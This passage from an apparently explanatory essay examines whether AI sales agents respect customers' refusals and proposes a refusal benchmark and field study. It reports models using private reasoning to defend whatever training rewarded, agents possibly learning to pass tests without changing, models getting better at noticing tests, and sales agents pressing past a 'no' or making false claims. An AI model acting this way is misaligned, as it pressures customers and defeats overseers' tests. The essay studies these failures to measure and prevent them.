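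OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives a less hopeful result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. Then they trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations the two copies behaved about equally well on most tests, and as agents they behaved no better or worse on average than a model that had read neither set.

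Both findings can be right, because the training differed. OpenAI used one set of fictional scenarios and left out ordinary safety training, while Kutasov and colleagues used a wider mix that included careful explanations. But a sales company that trains a well-behaved model on conversions is closer to the OpenAI experiment, and its reward also conflicts with what the model learned earlier. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is also pessimistic about Anthropic's own attempts, writing that alignment training often generalises badly and that work on Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow settings.

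A model can also use good principles to justify bad behaviour. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason in, the reasoning tended to defend whatever training had rewarded. A sales agent might reason that respecting the man means taking his reasons seriously, and that since he mentioned the price, it should tell him about the cheaper plan. Character training is worth adding for the refusals that other safeguards miss, but it would be reckless to rely on it alone in an agent that is also rewarded for each sale.

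### What existing tests measure

Some 2026 studies come close to testing respect for a refusal, but none of those described above reports rewarding an agent for stopping. The physiotherapy dialogues in *Never say never* were few and involved no training. SmartSalesBench ended the conversation automatically at a listed "hard no", so the agent did not have to decide whether to stop. Wang and colleagues did not report how often their agent asked again.

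A public benchmark that measured respect for refusals could speed up work on the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on a model for about half an hour at a time and kept improving its scores. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on larger models and on a separate benchmark. Developers could try the same approach with refusals, but they would need to keep part of the benchmark secret, or the agents might learn to pass the test without changing how they treat real people.

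### A test for refusal

A good test would train several copies of one model: one for sales only, one with a penalty, one that must stop at a refusal, one that earns no credit for changing people's answers, and one that must stop and also gets character training. Each copy would then talk to the same simulated customers.

Every customer would have an intention that the agent can't see. One would join if the gym offered an off-peak plan, and another would want a week to think. At least a third of the customers should, from some point onwards, want the conversation to end, with no hidden worry that a clever reply could resolve. Since the testers know each customer's intention, they can detect a refusal that the agent never let the customer express.

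| Measure | How to count it | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks after a refusal | People read the transcripts and mark each refusal and each later ask | Ignoring a no or treating it as an objection |
| Turns needed to leave | Count from the moment the customer wants to go until the conversation ends | Preventing a clear no |
| Clear refusals lost | Put the plain question to the same customers and compare their answers | Wording that makes people vague |
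| Conversations ended by mistake | Count customers who wanted more information and didn't get it | An oversensitive detector |
| False claims | Check the agent's statements against the facts about the gym | Deception |
| All of these for the most compliant 2% | Report their results separately | Picking on people who give in easily |

The simulated customers should differ from those used in training. In a negotiation game that Wang and colleagues also studied, an agent trained against one fixed partner reached agreement with that partner 89.7% of the time, but with an unfamiliar partner 59.6% of the time. An agent could likewise learn to respect one simulated customer's refusals but miss other customers' refusals.

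The test also has to be large. If an agent receives 300 refusals in a test and never asks anyone again, the true rate of asking again could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a company that receives a million refusals a year, that would mean 10,000 people asked again. The same result on 3,000 refusals would lower the bound to 0.1%.

Testers should judge the agent by what it does, even if it writes out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so an agent's notes may not reveal whether it recognised a refusal. OpenAI also raises the possibility that some alignment training only makes models better at noticing tests, so independent auditors should also check a random sample of real calls.

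Simulated customers can't regret a purchase, so the last stage needs real people. Researchers could recruit 30,000 who agree beforehand to receive a sales call and answer questions about it later. At random, a third would hear the plain question once, a third would talk to an agent that must stop at a refusal, and a third would talk to an agent that may make one retention attempt. Without the prior agreement, researchers would have to contact people who had refused in order to ask how they felt about being contacted. Anyone could still leave the study at any time. People who volunteer for sales calls are probably more patient than most, so the study would tend to understate how much the calls annoy people.

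The researchers would check on everyone after one, six and twelve months, recording who still paid for the gym, who used it, and who had asked for a refund, complained or blocked the number. They would also ask both the buyers and the people who refused whether they wished the gym had never called. If 5% of each group joined, each group would have about 500 buyers, enough to detect a difference in cancellations of roughly six percentage points, such as 20% against 26%, but not a much smaller one.

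For the 1,000 people in the example, an agent rewarded only for sales would average 97.5 sales. One that stops at every clear refusal would average 82.5, a loss of 15%, and one that also stops after a hesitant answer would average 50, a loss of 49%. The true loss is smaller if many of the people who joined after refusing or hesitating would have cancelled. For example, if 40% of those who joined after refusing left within a month, only nine of the 15 sales lost by stopping at clear refusals would have lasted.

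A gym that still has many people to call could replace those 15 sales by calling 300 new people once each, for perhaps $10 in call charges, though about 90 would refuse. A small-town gym that has already called everyone would lose the sales.
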